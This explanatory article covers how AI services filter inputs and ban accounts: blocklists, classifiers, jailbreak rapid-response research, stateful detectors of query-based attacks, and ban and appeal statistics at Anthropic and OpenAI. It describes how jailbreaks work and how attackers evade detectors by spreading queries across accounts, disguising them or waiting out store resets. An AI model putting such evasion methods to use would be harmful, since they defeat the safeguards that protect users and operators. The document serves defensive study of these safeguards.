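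OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. In a news report quoted by Mind Matters, the company identified the tool as an internal privacy tool. By 3 December OpenAI had unblocked the name, but the other five names still produced errors, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

While ChatGPT was blocking the name David Mayer, a teacher with a student of that name could not have used it to sort the class register. Ars Technica also points out that outsiders could exploit such a filter by putting a listed name into material ChatGPT would read, which would end someone else's session. A New York Times report, excerpted in AI Incident Database's *Incident 855*, describes an earlier case in which a David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester, spent his last years dealing with the consequences of a terror watch list because a Chechen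 rebel on it had once used his name. Nobody has shown that ChatGPT's filter had anything to do with him.

### Where a list becomes a classifier

When a list blocks something by mistake, the operator can find the responsible entry and delete it. A trained classifier has no such entry, because each labelled training example slightly changes many of the model's parameters. Correcting a mistake means training the model further or moving its threshold, and either may change decisions about other queries. But a classifier can recognise harmful inputs that don't closely resemble any single training example.

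Like a classifier, an embedding list relies on a trained model, which computes the distances, but its entries remain separate. *Latent Guard* (2024) proposes such a list of concepts for image generators. A trained component checks whether a prompt expresses a listed concept, even if the listed word doesn't appear. The operator can add or remove a concept without retraining the component.

One distance threshold rarely suits all entries. *Case as Judge* (2026) gives each stored example its own threshold, a label and the reason for that label. Only examples that are similar enough to a new text can vote on how to classify it. The quiz organiser could then set a strict threshold for the lake question, so that questions about Scotland get through, and a looser one for a question that people might phrase in many ways.

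*Class-RAG* (2024) goes a step further towards a classifier. It keeps one library of unsafe examples and another of safe ones, finds the examples in each that are closest to the query, and passes them to a language model trained to classify the query. An operator who learns of a wrongly blocked question can add it to the safe library. This makes the mistake less likely to recur, but the language model may still block the question.

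Operators can also use a few observed attacks to build a much broader filter. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to give harmful answers it was trained to refuse. They gave the defender a few successful examples of each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of each kind, and the defender used these and harmless queries to build a filter. The researchers compared several filters, including regular expressions written by a language model, a simple classifier that works on embeddings, and an existing input classifier that they trained further.

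The further-trained classifier did best. After one example of each kind of attack, it cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and of unseen variants by a factor of more than 15. The regular expressions also cut the success rate of the familiar kinds by a factor of more than 15, but they and the embedding filter lost more of their effect on the variants. This fits the quiz example, which suggests that a filter that stays close to the literal text or to known examples works less well on new forms.

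The trained classifier caused little increase in refusals of harmless queries. The increase may be somewhat larger in real use, because the researchers trained and tested the classifier on queries from the same collection, from which other software had already removed inappropriate content. The classifier would probably make most of its mistakes on borderline questions, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. The method also assumes that the provider discovers jailbreaks after they succeed, because it has no examples to imitate until then.

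A fifteenfold reduction may also protect less than it seems to when an attacker can try again. If it lowered the success rate of a single attempt from 30% to 2%, someone who made 50 independent attempts would still have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The operator therefore has reason to act against accounts whose inputs are repeatedly blocked, as well as to improve the filter.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) argues more generally that neither rules nor stored attacks can keep up with new ones. An attack in a new form matches no existing rule, and a system that stores attacks can recognise one only after receiving it, and even then often misses its variants. The paper instead proposes searching live traffic for the filter's failures, having people confirm a small number of them and retraining the filter. Because this is a competing system, the paper's criticism of the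 others may be biased, but Peng and colleagues' results on unseen variants support that criticism.

Large companies have kept both lists and trained classifiers. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (2025), a paper from the video platform TikTok, describes an embedding list that works alongside trained classifiers. When a new harmful trend appears, staff can use the list as a quick fix, and a match also shows them which example led to the decision.

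Microsoft's default settings in late 2025 likewise combined filtering models with blocklists. Customers could set how severe content must be before the models block it, with separate thresholds for prompts and completions. By August 2026, Microsoft also offered custom categories on its *Foundry Safety* page. A customer supplies examples of unwanted content and trains a new filter on them. A bank could use such a filter to stop its chatbot from giving investment advice, which people can ask for in many ways, and still use a word list to block the code name of its merger.

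## How does a service recognise queries that resemble earlier ones?

Someone has to choose the entries for the word lists, file hashes and stored examples described so far. Stateful detection instead compares each query with earlier queries to the service, so it can detect an attack on a picture that nobody has listed. It works only if the attack involves a series of similar queries, as most query-based attacks on classifiers do.

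### Why query-based attacks send near-duplicates

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a photograph of a dog as a cat, but can see only the labels it returns. The attacker learns very little from a single label, because almost every slightly altered picture of a dog still gets the label "dog".

Chen and colleagues tested their detector against two attacks that solve this problem. Both start with a picture of a cat and change it step by step towards the photograph of the dog, while keeping the label "cat". To find the direction of each step, NES sends slight variations of the current picture, about 200 per step in its usual settings, and counts how often each label comes back. The Boundary Attack moves along the boundary where the label changes from "cat" to "dog", looking for the point nearest to the dog photograph. On average, NES sent about 325,000 queries per finished picture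 and the Boundary Attack sent about 14,700.

The variations have to stay close to the current picture, because a distant one would show how the model behaves elsewhere. The steps also have to be small, or the attacker would overshoot the boundary and lose the label. An attacker could send less similar queries but would learn less from each.

### The parts of a stateful detector

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, describe the general form of these defences. A feature extractor *H* turns each query into a shorter representation, which should change little when the query changes little. The query store holds the representations of earlier queries. A similarity measure *d* gives the distance between two representations, and the threshold τ is the largest distance that counts as a match.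 The software flags a query *x* if

min *d*(*H*(*x*), *H*(*z*)) ≤ τ

where the minimum is over all stored queries *z*. The operator also has to choose a response, such as rejecting the query or closing the account.

An embedding blocklist uses the same test to compare queries with examples the operator picked because they are harmful. When a service compares a query with earlier queries instead, a match shows only that the two are alike, so the defence depends on honest users rarely sending near-copies.

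### One store per account

In the design of Chen and colleagues, the software stores each account's recent queries separately, either for a fixed time or up to a fixed number. A small neural network, the encoder, turns each picture into 256 numbers, and the software stores only those. Storing full pictures would take up more space and put customers' privacy at greater risk. Full pictures would also be harder to compare, because shifting a picture slightly to one side changes most of its pixel values, even though it looks the same to a person.

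The researchers trained the encoder on pairs of pictures. Some pairs consisted of a picture and an altered copy, for example one that they had rotated or brightened. Others consisted of two different pictures. Training reduces the quantity

*L* = ‖*e*ᵢ − *e*ₚ‖² + max(0, *m*² − ‖*e*ⱼ − *e*ₙ‖²)

where *e*ᵢ and *e*ₚ are the codes of a picture and its altered copy, and *e*ⱼ and *e*ₙ are the codes of two different pictures. The first term pulls the copies together. The second pushes different pictures apart until they are at least *m* from each other, after which it is zero and has no further effect.

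When a new query *x* arrives, the software finds the 50 most similar queries from the same account and averages their distances:

*D*(*x*) = (1/50) × Σ ‖*E*(*x*) − *E*(*z*ᵢ)‖ for *i* = 1 to 50

*E* is the encoder and the *z*ᵢ are the 50 nearest stored queries. If *D*(*x*) falls below the threshold, the operator cancels the account and deletes its stored queries. In tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny pictures, using more neighbours allowed a looser threshold at the same rate of false positives, but the gain levelled off at about 50. With 50 neighbours, the software cannot flag anyone who has sent fewer than 50 earlier queries.

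Both attacks eventually succeeded every time, but the software first detected the Boundary Attack 288 times and NES 6,377 times. An attacker loses an account with each detection, so producing one altered picture would take roughly as many accounts as there were detections.

They differ so much almost entirely because the attacks vary in length. Dividing queries by detections gives about 51 in both cases. The software needs 50 neighbours before it can flag anything, flags the attack almost immediately afterwards and then empties its store. In effect, each account gets about 51 queries. An attack that needed 1,000 queries would use up about 20 accounts, and one that needed 40 would not be detected.

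The researchers also tried disguising the queries. The most effective disguise allowed about 138 queries per account, so the attack still needed about 97 accounts. An attacker who somehow knew when the next detection was due could keep using a single account by waiting, before each detection, until the service had deleted its stored queries. If the operator kept queries for 100 hours, 97 such waits would take more than a year.

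Storage for this design is cheap. Chen and colleagues calculated that a customer who sent 1,800 queries a minute continuously for 100 hours would fill 5.5 gigabytes, which would have cost the operator about 14 cents a month. But an attacker who divides the work among enough accounts to keep each below 50 queries never triggers a detection, so the strength of the defence depends on how much it costs to get another account.

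### One store for everyone

Li and colleagues' defence, Blacklight, compares every query with the recent queries of all customers. It first rounds the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, by dividing each by 50 and dropping the remainder. This leaves only six levels and removes many of an attacker's tiny changes.

The software then writes the values in one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values, called a window. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so it has 3,072 − 20 + 1 = 3,053 overlapping windows. Li and colleagues used windows of 50 values for large photographs.

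Next, the software computes a cryptographic hash of each window, mixing in a secret random value called a salt so that outsiders cannot calculate the same hashes. Changing one value in the picture would alter a hash of the whole picture, but it alters only the hashes of the windows that contain that value, at most 20 of the 3,053.

Finally, the software keeps the 50 largest hashes as the picture's fingerprint. Choosing the largest is arbitrary, but using the same rule every time selects mostly the same windows from two similar pictures. If the software picked 50 windows at random each time, even two identical pictures would share fewer than one window on average.

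The following toy example has eight pixel values, windows of three and invented two-digit hashes. The software keeps the four largest.

| Step | Original | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 12, 60, 130, 210, 220, 90, 40, 160 | 14, 57, 133, 208, 223, 93, 44, 148 |
| Levels | 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 1, 0, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 1, 0, 2 |
| Windows | 012, 124, 244, 441, 410, 103 | 012, 124, 244, 441, 410, 102 |
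| Hashes | 17, 83, 52, 95, 31, 68 | 17, 83, 52, 95, 31, 40 |
| Fingerprint | 95, 83, 68, 52 | 95, 83, 52, 40 |

All eight pixel values differ, but only the last one changes level, and it appears in only one window. The two fingerprints therefore share three of their four hashes (95, 83 and 52). If the software flags any query that shares more than half its hashes with a stored one, it flags the altered copy. Blacklight uses the same proportion, flagging a query that shares more than 25 of its 50 hashes with any single earlier query.

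Blacklight searches earlier queries from all accounts, so it finds a match even when one account sends the original and another sends the altered copy. An attacker with a hundred accounts therefore gets no more answers than an attacker with one. This is why Blacklight can reject queries without closing accounts.

### How the two designs compare

Li and colleagues tested both designs on CIFAR-10 against five attacks, including the Boundary Attack and two versions of NES. The last four rows of the table give their results, except the 0.1% figure, which Chen and colleagues set in advance.

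| | Chen and colleagues | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| Query store | One per account, cleared after each detection | One for all accounts, cleared about once a day |
| Stored for each picture | 256 numbers | 50 hashes |
| Response | Cancel the account | Reject the query |
| Harmless pictures flagged | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Average queries before the first detection | 52 to 54 | 2 to 28 |
| Share of an attack's queries flagged | 1.0% to 1.8% | 68.8% to 99.6% |
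| Attacks that still succeeded | 78% to 100% | None within 100,000 queries |

The older design flags a low share of queries mostly because it clears its store. If the software needs 50 more queries after each flag before it can flag another, it can't flag much more than 2% of them. If attackers can replace accounts freely, as Li and colleagues assume, they can get all they need from the other 98%. The older design would compare much better if accounts were expensive.

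Li and colleagues also tested Blacklight on handwritten digits, traffic signs and larger photographs. It detected every attack, and none succeeded within 100,000 queries. Four of the attacks were detected after two to seven queries on average. The Boundary Attack took 19 to 48, and about a third of its queries on the smaller pictures got through. The results for handwritten digits add little, because most of those attacks didn't finish within 100,000 queries even without a defence, whereas the median undefended attack on CIFAR-10 took 760 to 6,447 queries, depending on the method.

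Since attacks keep getting shorter, the researchers also simulated more efficient attacks by keeping only an evenly spaced sample of each attack's queries. With 50 queries, Blacklight detected at least 89% of each kind of attack. With ten, it detected between 31% and 100%, depending on the kind. A global store thus does much better than a per-account store against short attacks, but it needs at least two similar queries to find a match.

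### What a global store costs

A store of fingerprints from all customers grows much faster than a store for one customer. A fingerprint of 50 hashes at 32 bytes each takes up 1,600 bytes, so a million queries need about 1.6 gigabytes. A modern server can easily hold that, but a service with 100 million queries a day would collect about 160 gigabytes daily.

Searching the store is harder than filling it. Comparing one photograph directly with a million others took 23 minutes on the researchers' server. Fingerprints allow a much faster search that works like a book's index. The software looks up each of the 50 hashes to find the earlier queries that contained it, then counts which query appears most often. In Li and colleagues' tests, Blacklight searched 100,000 fingerprints in a few milliseconds, and the time hardly increased as the store grew. In Chen and colleagues' design, search time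 grows in proportion to the store, and Li and colleagues believe this is why the design clears its store so often.

Blacklight's operator also has to clear the stored fingerprints from time to time, for example once a day, and can change the salt then. An attacker can then send a few more queries before the matches begin again. Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who stopped after each rejection and resumed after the next reset. The fastest attack needed 1,092 resets on average, or about three years at one reset a day. It advanced by only about one query per reset, so a future attack that needed 100 queries might take a little over three months. Keeping fingerprints longer would slow attackers further, but it would require more storage and leave a longer record of what customers sent.

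As with a list of perceptual hashes, accidental matches become more common as the store grows. A threshold that works well for a small service may therefore be too loose for a large one.

Exact copies can cause false positives in ordinary use. If two customers upload the same product photograph on the same day, the copies have identical fingerprints, and Blacklight rejects the second. It also rejects a picture that a customer's software resends after a lost connection. Collections such as CIFAR-10 contain few exact copies, so a false-positive rate measured on them won't reflect most of these cases. An operator could make an exception for exact copies, since an attacker learns nothing new from sending the same picture twice.

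A global store also creates privacy risks. Blacklight keeps one-way hashes, which reveal much less than pictures would, and regular deletion limits how far back the record goes. But a customer whose query is rejected can learn that somebody else recently sent the same picture. This matters more for a leaked document or a private picture than for a popular stock photograph. A per-account store avoids the problem because it compares each customer's queries only with that customer's earlier ones.

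### Programs that don't look alike

The same approach works less well for malware classifiers, which sort programs into harmful and harmless ones. Such a classifier typically represents a program as a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it uses a certain system function or contacts a certain network address. An attacker can't change one of these features slightly, and has to keep the program working. But the attacker can change many features at once without affecting what the program does, so two queries from one attack may look quite different.

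Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, combined similarity with other signs of an attack. Their software keeps the latest 10,000 queries from all users and gives each new query six scores. The simplest measures similarity:

*S*₁ = (average distance − smallest distance) / average distance

The average distance is the number of features in which two programs in the training data typically differ. The smallest distance is the number of features in which the new program differs from its closest match in the store. If programs usually differ in 200 features and the new program differs from its closest match in ten, the score is 0.95.

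Another score rises when the new program shares unusually many features with an earlier one, since the features that make a program harmful must stay in place throughout an attack. Two scores detect programs with unusually many features in total. The remaining two use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress ordinary examples and rebuild them. If it rebuilds a program's features badly, the combination is probably unusual. A small trained model then combines all six scores to predict whether an attack is under way.

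If MalProtect decides that a query is part of an attack, it returns the label "malware". The attacker can't distinguish this from a real failure to evade detection and may keep trying in vain. But a developer whose harmless program triggers a false positive gets the same label, with no hint that the service never examined the program properly.

Rashid and Such attacked several classifiers, using one collection of Windows programs and two of Android programs. Without a stateful defence, attackers who saw only the labels got more than 70% of their malware past the classifiers on average. Earlier stateful defences still let through over 60% in most cases. MalProtect let through at most about 18%, and it detected attacks after two to seven queries on average, depending on the collection. Attackers who also had the classifier's training data got at most about 20% through. The autoencoder contributed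 most to MalProtect's decisions, ahead of the similarity scores.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older designs, which were built for other data. Rashid and Such could not use the image encoder of Chen and colleagues, and they tested a simple distance-based defence instead of Blacklight. They also trained MalProtect's decision model on simulated attacks, so it may do worse against unfamiliar kinds. Still, the results suggest that a similarity detector built for images must be redesigned to work on other kinds of data.

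MalProtect is also limited by its small store, which holds only 10,000 queries. A service that receives a million queries a day would fill it in about 14 minutes, so a slow attack could still be under way after its early queries had been dropped. A larger store would take longer to search. The search already took up to 0.6 seconds per query in the researchers' tests, and this time grows in proportion to the size of the store.

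### Catching more attacks means flagging more honest users

Hooda and colleagues tried to work out mathematically how good the trade-off between detection and false positives can be. In their model, an attacker adds a random change δ to a picture. The smallest factor by which the feature extractor stretches the distance between two pictures is *K*₁, and the largest is *K*₂.

The software detects the altered picture if its features lie within τ of the original's. As those features are at least *K*₁ times as far apart as the pictures,

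detection rate ≤ Pr(‖δ‖ ≤ τ / *K*₁)

Two honest pictures *x*₁ and *x*₂ cause a false positive if their features lie within τ of each other. This always happens when the pictures are close enough, so

false-positive rate ≥ Pr(‖*x*₁ − *x*₂‖ ≤ τ / *K*₂)

Raising τ raises both right-hand sides. Hooda and colleagues combine the two inequalities to remove τ and get

detection rate ≤ Pr(‖δ‖ ≤ (*K*₂ / *K*₁) × *M* / (1 − false-positive rate))

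where *M* is the average distance between two honest pictures. An operator who accepts fewer false positives has to accept a lower ceiling on detection. The ceiling also falls if the attacker makes larger changes or if honest pictures resemble one another more.

However, this ceiling is close to 100% for realistic attacks. *K*₂ cannot be smaller than *K*₁, so the ceiling drops noticeably only when the attacker's changes are about as large as the distance between two unrelated pictures. Attack queries are normally much closer together than that. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the trade-off but very little idea of its size.

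Their experiments are more informative. They tested the feature extractors of Blacklight and of PIHA, another image defence, based on a perceptual hash, at different thresholds. Most of the tests measured false positives on a million pictures. Catching more attack queries always meant flagging more harmless pictures, and this trade-off got worse as the attacker's changes got larger. But larger changes also gave the attacker a poorer estimate of which way to move next, so the queries that are hardest to detect are also the least useful to the attacker.

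### Stills from a fixed camera

Customers differ widely in how similar their own queries are to each other, and the average distance *M* doesn't show this. A shop that sends a still from its security camera every few seconds produces near-duplicates all day, because each image shows the same shelves. A service that based its threshold on unrelated pictures would reject almost all of this shop's queries.

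Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust*, proposed a second test to tell such customers from attackers. Their software first groups similar queries using windows and hashes, much as Blacklight does, and adds some random rounding to make the comparison harder to predict. It applies the second test only to groups of at least 15 queries.

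The second test uses the model's confidence scores, which the operator can see even if customers receive only the label. The software tracks the score for the class that the model gave to the first picture in the group. An attacker bases each query on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift as the attack proceeds. Scores for pictures from a fixed camera should mostly go up and down at random. The software applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical check of whether earlier values in a series help to predict later ones. It flags the group if the probability of seeing such a pattern by chance is below 0.025.

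The researchers compared their method with Blacklight using 100 sets of each kind, with 50 queries per set.

| Sets flagged, out of 100 | Blacklight, usual settings | Blacklight, retuned | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated pictures | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One picture with random noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Retuning Blacklight removed the false positives but made it miss more than half the attacks. The new method got every set right, also on CIFAR-10.

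In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues hid the first 50 queries of each attack among thousands of harmless pictures. On the larger photographs, an average of 6% of the queries their method flagged were harmless, against 42% for Blacklight with its usual settings. They call this the "false-positive rate", but that term usually means the share of harmless queries that are flagged, so these figures are not comparable with the 0.1% that Chen and colleagues used.

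The researchers also shuffled the camera stills in this experiment, which would have removed any gradual change in their scores. The test with successive stills is more convincing, although a street camera at dusk might produce the kind of drift the method is meant to detect, because the light fades from one picture to the next.

The second test also delays detection. The software needed an average of about 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on the larger photographs, whereas Blacklight usually needed fewer than ten in its developers' tests. An attack of fewer than 15 queries would never reach the second test. An operator with many camera customers might accept this delay, but the method would be less useful to one whose customers send unrelated pictures.

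In 2023, Feng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around a particular kind of detector, beat the stateful defences they tested. The high detection rates for the earlier designs therefore apply mainly to attackers who use standard methods unchanged. Lee and colleagues report that their method withstood an adaptive attack, but independent groups had not yet had much time to try to break it.

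### How far this applies to language models

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, and much of it from pictures of only 32 × 32 pixels. In the version of Blacklight published in 2022, Li and colleagues tested eight attacks instead of five and showed how the method could extend to text classification, which assigns a label to a passage, such as "positive" for a film review. None of the tests described above involved a language model that writes answers, so their detection rates do not apply to chatbots.

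Honest queries to a language model are often near-duplicates. A chat program typically resends the whole conversation with each new message, so every query contains most of the previous one. Companies that build products on a model also often put the same instructions before every customer's question. If a shop's chatbot sends 800 words of instructions followed by a 20-word question, two queries from different shoppers share about 98% of their text. Software that fingerprinted the whole text would flag nearly all of these queries. To avoid this, it would have to separate the new message from the rest, which is difficult if each developer arranges the text differently.

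Attackers can reword a request so thoroughly that few windows of text stay the same. Embeddings would catch more of these rewordings but would also flag more legitimate questions. For example, thousands of students may put the same homework question to a chatbot on the same evening, and a service using a global store with a loose similarity threshold would treat them as one attacker.

There is some evidence that stateful detection can hinder copying. Hooda and colleagues report that SEAT, a stateful defence against model extraction, could force an attacker to use as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. They attribute this to the similarity of the queries, and give the example of a copying method that makes each query by slightly altering the previous one. Distilling a language model doesn't require such similar queries, although prompts written from a common template may still help the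 operator link the accounts that send them.

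## How do entries get onto a blocklist, and how are mistakes corrected?

A match in a query store may lead to only one rejected query. Operators usually want more evidence before they list an account or address, because the entry will also block future queries.

### From a signal to an entry

Software usually gives the first sign of a violation. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company uses classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists to find violations, and also acts on reports from users and outsiders. One list can supply entries for another, as when an uploaded file matches a list of known hashes and the operator may then add the uploader's account to its list of banned customers.

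Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each a version of Claude that looks for one kind of violation, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). It also compares uploads with hashes of known child sexual abuse images. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that the company sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Hash matches led to 12,614 of them, about 84%, and a classifier for images not already on a hash list led to another 2,018.

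Other entries begin with a tip from another company or with an investigation, such as the one in which Anthropic's staff compared request metadata with the public profiles of people at Moonshot AI.

How sure the operator should be depends on what it means to do. Let *p* be the probability that an account is abusive, *B* the harm that a ban would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm that a ban would do to an innocent customer. A ban does more good than harm if

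*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a wrong ban does nine times as much harm as leaving one abuser alone, the operator should be more than 90% sure that a user is abusive before banning them. A CAPTCHA takes an innocent user only a few seconds, so a much weaker suspicion can justify one. Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but rough estimates are enough to show that a threshold suitable for a warning is too low for a permanent ban.

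OpenAI considers the law, the severity of a violation and any earlier violations, and its responses range from a warning to closing the account. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated violations of the usage policy, breaches of the terms of service and creating an account from an unsupported location as grounds for a ban. 新智元's *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (2026), a rather sensational Chinese article, includes a complaint that Anthropic closed a Claude account 15 minutes after registration, before its owner had sent a message. An unsupported location could explain the closure, since that ground does not depend on what the customer writes, but nobody has confirmed the story or the reason.

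The operator also has to decide whether a person should review the case first. OpenAI says only that its staff "may" review flagged content. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. If each review took five minutes, reviewing every ban would have required about 900 full-time staff, and reviewing only the 398,000 appeals would have required about 32. A company that bans accounts on this scale almost certainly automates most of the decisions, and may keep its reviewers for difficult cases and complaints.

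The scope of an entry can matter as much as whether it is correct. TechRadar's *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake* describes a software developer, Noah Dunnagan, who reported on 28 November 2026 that he had lost his entire Google account, including his e-mail, his photographs and Antigravity, Google's AI programming tool. Google's message suggested that a bot might have created the account. The company later admitted an error in an automated scan and said that the ban had nothing to do with his use of AI. It added that people who break the rules of its AI products lose access to those products before they lose the whole account. This order is sensible because someone who wrongly loses a programming tool can temporarily use another, whereas someone who loses their e-mail may also be unable to reset passwords elsewhere or receive the answer to an appeal.

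### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

As an example with invented figures, suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 1,000 of them abusive. A detector catches 90% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. In the last column, the operator acts only if the detector and a second signal both flag the account. The second signal catches 80% of abusive accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

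| | Accounts | Flagged by the detector | Flagged by both signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 1,000 | 900 | 720 |
| Innocent | 999,000 | 4,995 | 50 |
| Share of flags that are right | | 15% | 94% |

If the operator bans every account that the first detector flags, it makes 900 correct bans and 4,995 wrong ones, so only about 15% of its bans are right. Most of the bans are wrong, even though the detector flags only 0.5% of innocent accounts, because there are 999 innocent accounts for every abusive one.

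The same calculation is easier to extend when written with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of abusive accounts flagged / share of innocent accounts flagged)

Before any flag, the odds that an account is abusive are 1 to 999. A flag from the first detector multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.005 = 180, which gives about 0.18 to 1, or 15%. The second signal multiplies them by 0.8 / 0.01 = 80, which gives about 14 to 1, or 94%. Requiring both signals means the operator misses 280 abusive accounts instead of 100.

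The second multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent, meaning that an innocent account flagged by one is no more likely than other innocent accounts to be flagged by the other. Two detectors that both react to VPN connections would not be independent. If the second signal also flagged half of the 4,995 innocent accounts, the operator would make about 2,500 wrong bans and 720 correct ones, so only 22% of bans would be right. A second classifier trained on the same data may therefore add little. A payment record or an investigator's finding is more likely to help, because its errors have different causes.

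Running a detector only on groups of accounts where abuse is common also raises the share of bans that are correct. If all 1,000 abusive accounts were among 10,000 that had registered in the past week, and the operator ran the first detector only on those, it would wrongly flag just 45 accounts and 95% of its bans would be correct. A large number of bans doesn't by itself mean that a large share are mistaken, since a service that receives millions of automated registrations may ban millions of accounts with few mistakes.

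### How long should an entry last?

Internet providers reassign many IP addresses, so an entry for one may soon block the wrong household. An account normally stays with the person who opened it, so a ban that was correct when issued will probably still affect the right person months later. The table covers other entries in the same way.

| Entry | What changes over time | Reasonable life |
|---|---|---|
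| Single IP address | The provider gives it to another customer | Hours or days, renewed if the abuse continues |
| Range belonging to a hosting company | The owner leases it to someone else | Weeks or months, then a new check |
| Phone number | The phone company reissues it | Months |
| Word linked to a news event | The event passes | Until a fixed review date |
| API key | Nothing, since no other customer gets it | Permanent |
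| Account | Seldom changes hands | Permanent, with a right of appeal |
| Hash of a confirmed abuse image | Nothing | Permanent |

If an operator adds 1,000 addresses a day and never removes any, the list holds 365,000 addresses after a year. If abusers keep an address for five days on average and leave at random times, they are still using only about 5,000 of those addresses, or 1.4%. The other 360,000 entries give no protection, and many block new holders of the addresses.

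If each entry expired after seven days, the list would hold 7,000 addresses, of which about 3,800 would still be controlled by abusers. The operator would lose about 1,200 useful entries by deleting them too early. This does little harm if the detector is still running, because it can list those addresses again when the abuse continues. Many operators also lengthen the block each time the abuse recurs, from an hour to a day and then to a week, so that persistent abuse keeps an address on the list without anyone having to decide how long the block should last.

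Lists of words go out of date more slowly, but people may not notice when they do. An employee who finds an old entry with no explanation has little reason to delete it, since any trouble that follows would be their fault, and most of the people it blocks will never complain. Recording a date and a reason for each entry would make it much easier to decide whether to delete it.

Expiry also corrects mistakes without anyone having to find them. If an operator wrongly lists an address for a day, the mistake ends the next day even if the affected household never learns of it. A wrong permanent account ban lasts until somebody successfully challenges it, so an operator that issues such bans relies more on appeals than one that keeps a short-lived address list.

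Some account bans should end for other reasons. If a thief got an account banned, its owner needs it back after securing it. A user banned for living in an unsupported country may since have moved to a supported one.

### How often do companies reverse their bans?

Anthropic publishes its total number of bans every half-year. It reported 1.1 million for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, August 2025). The total was 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 and almost eight times that for the first half of 2026.

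| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Appeals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1,100,000 | 36,000 | 33 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 51 |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 36 |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 35 |

Anthropic reversed about 1,500 bans on appeal in late 2024, or 4% of the number of appeals. In late 2025 it reversed 1,700, or 3%, and in the first half of 2026 it reversed 42,000, or 11%. These percentages are approximate because Anthropic may not decide a June appeal until July.

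The rise to 11% could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, or that it reviewed appeals more carefully. In its 2025 editions, Anthropic described bans as a response to breaches of its usage policy. In the 2026 editions, it also cited the terms of service and the policy on supported regions. Some of the growth in bans may therefore come from enforcing more rules, or from counting more kinds of ban.

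The appeal rate hardly changed as the number of bans rose. Perhaps many of the additional bans affected real people, since one might expect fewer appeals over accounts that software created in bulk, where losing a single account matters little. But a seller with thousands of closed accounts could also automate the appeals.

The 2026 figures don't establish how many of Anthropic's bans were mistakes. The 42,000 reversals are 0.4% of all bans, but this is closer to a minimum for the share of mistakes than to an estimate, because more than 96% of bans were never appealed. 新智元 took the figures as evidence that appealing is almost pointless and that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand people by mistake than miss one offender. The figures don't show this, because a refused appeal may come from someone who broke the rules.

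If the people who didn't appeal were as likely to be innocent as those who did, and Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, about 1.2 million of the bans would have been mistakes. That estimate is probably too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal. Still, some of them won't know how to appeal, or will switch to another company's model instead. Anthropic could get a better estimate by having people review a random sample of all bans, including those that nobody appealed.

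Social media and other online platforms reverse a larger share of appealed decisions. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) cites a European Commission review from 17 February 2026, which found that platforms in the EU had reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed. But this figure combines removed posts with suspended accounts. A platform that restores a post risks much less than a model provider that restores the account of someone who may be writing malware, so their reversal rates could differ even if they review appeals equally well.

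To reverse a mistaken ban, the operator has to reopen the account and remove any entries it added at the same time for the customer's card and phone number, or the next check may close the account again. The operator should also correct the case in any data it uses to train detectors, which may otherwise learn to repeat the mistake.

### The complaints about OpenAI

OpenAI has confirmed that it wrongly suspended some accounts in June 2026. In a status notice, OpenAI attributed the suspensions to an unspecified "issue" and said that it had restored access and was still dealing with the effects on subscriptions and credits. It did not say how many accounts were affected. In the forum thread *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, one user quoted an e-mail in which OpenAI apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" the account, which came back without its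 paid subscription.

The confirmed error made other bans from the same month harder to judge. In *Account Deactivated*, a customer called rvarella asked whether the error explained a ban on 5 June, and said an earlier appeal had been refused automatically. A member of OpenAI's support staff confirmed the known issue and recommended another appeal, but rvarella said the system wouldn't accept one. The employee later replied that the responsible team had reviewed the account and would not restore it, and gave no further reason. Outsiders can't tell whether the ban was correct or a mistake that OpenAI failed to recognise.

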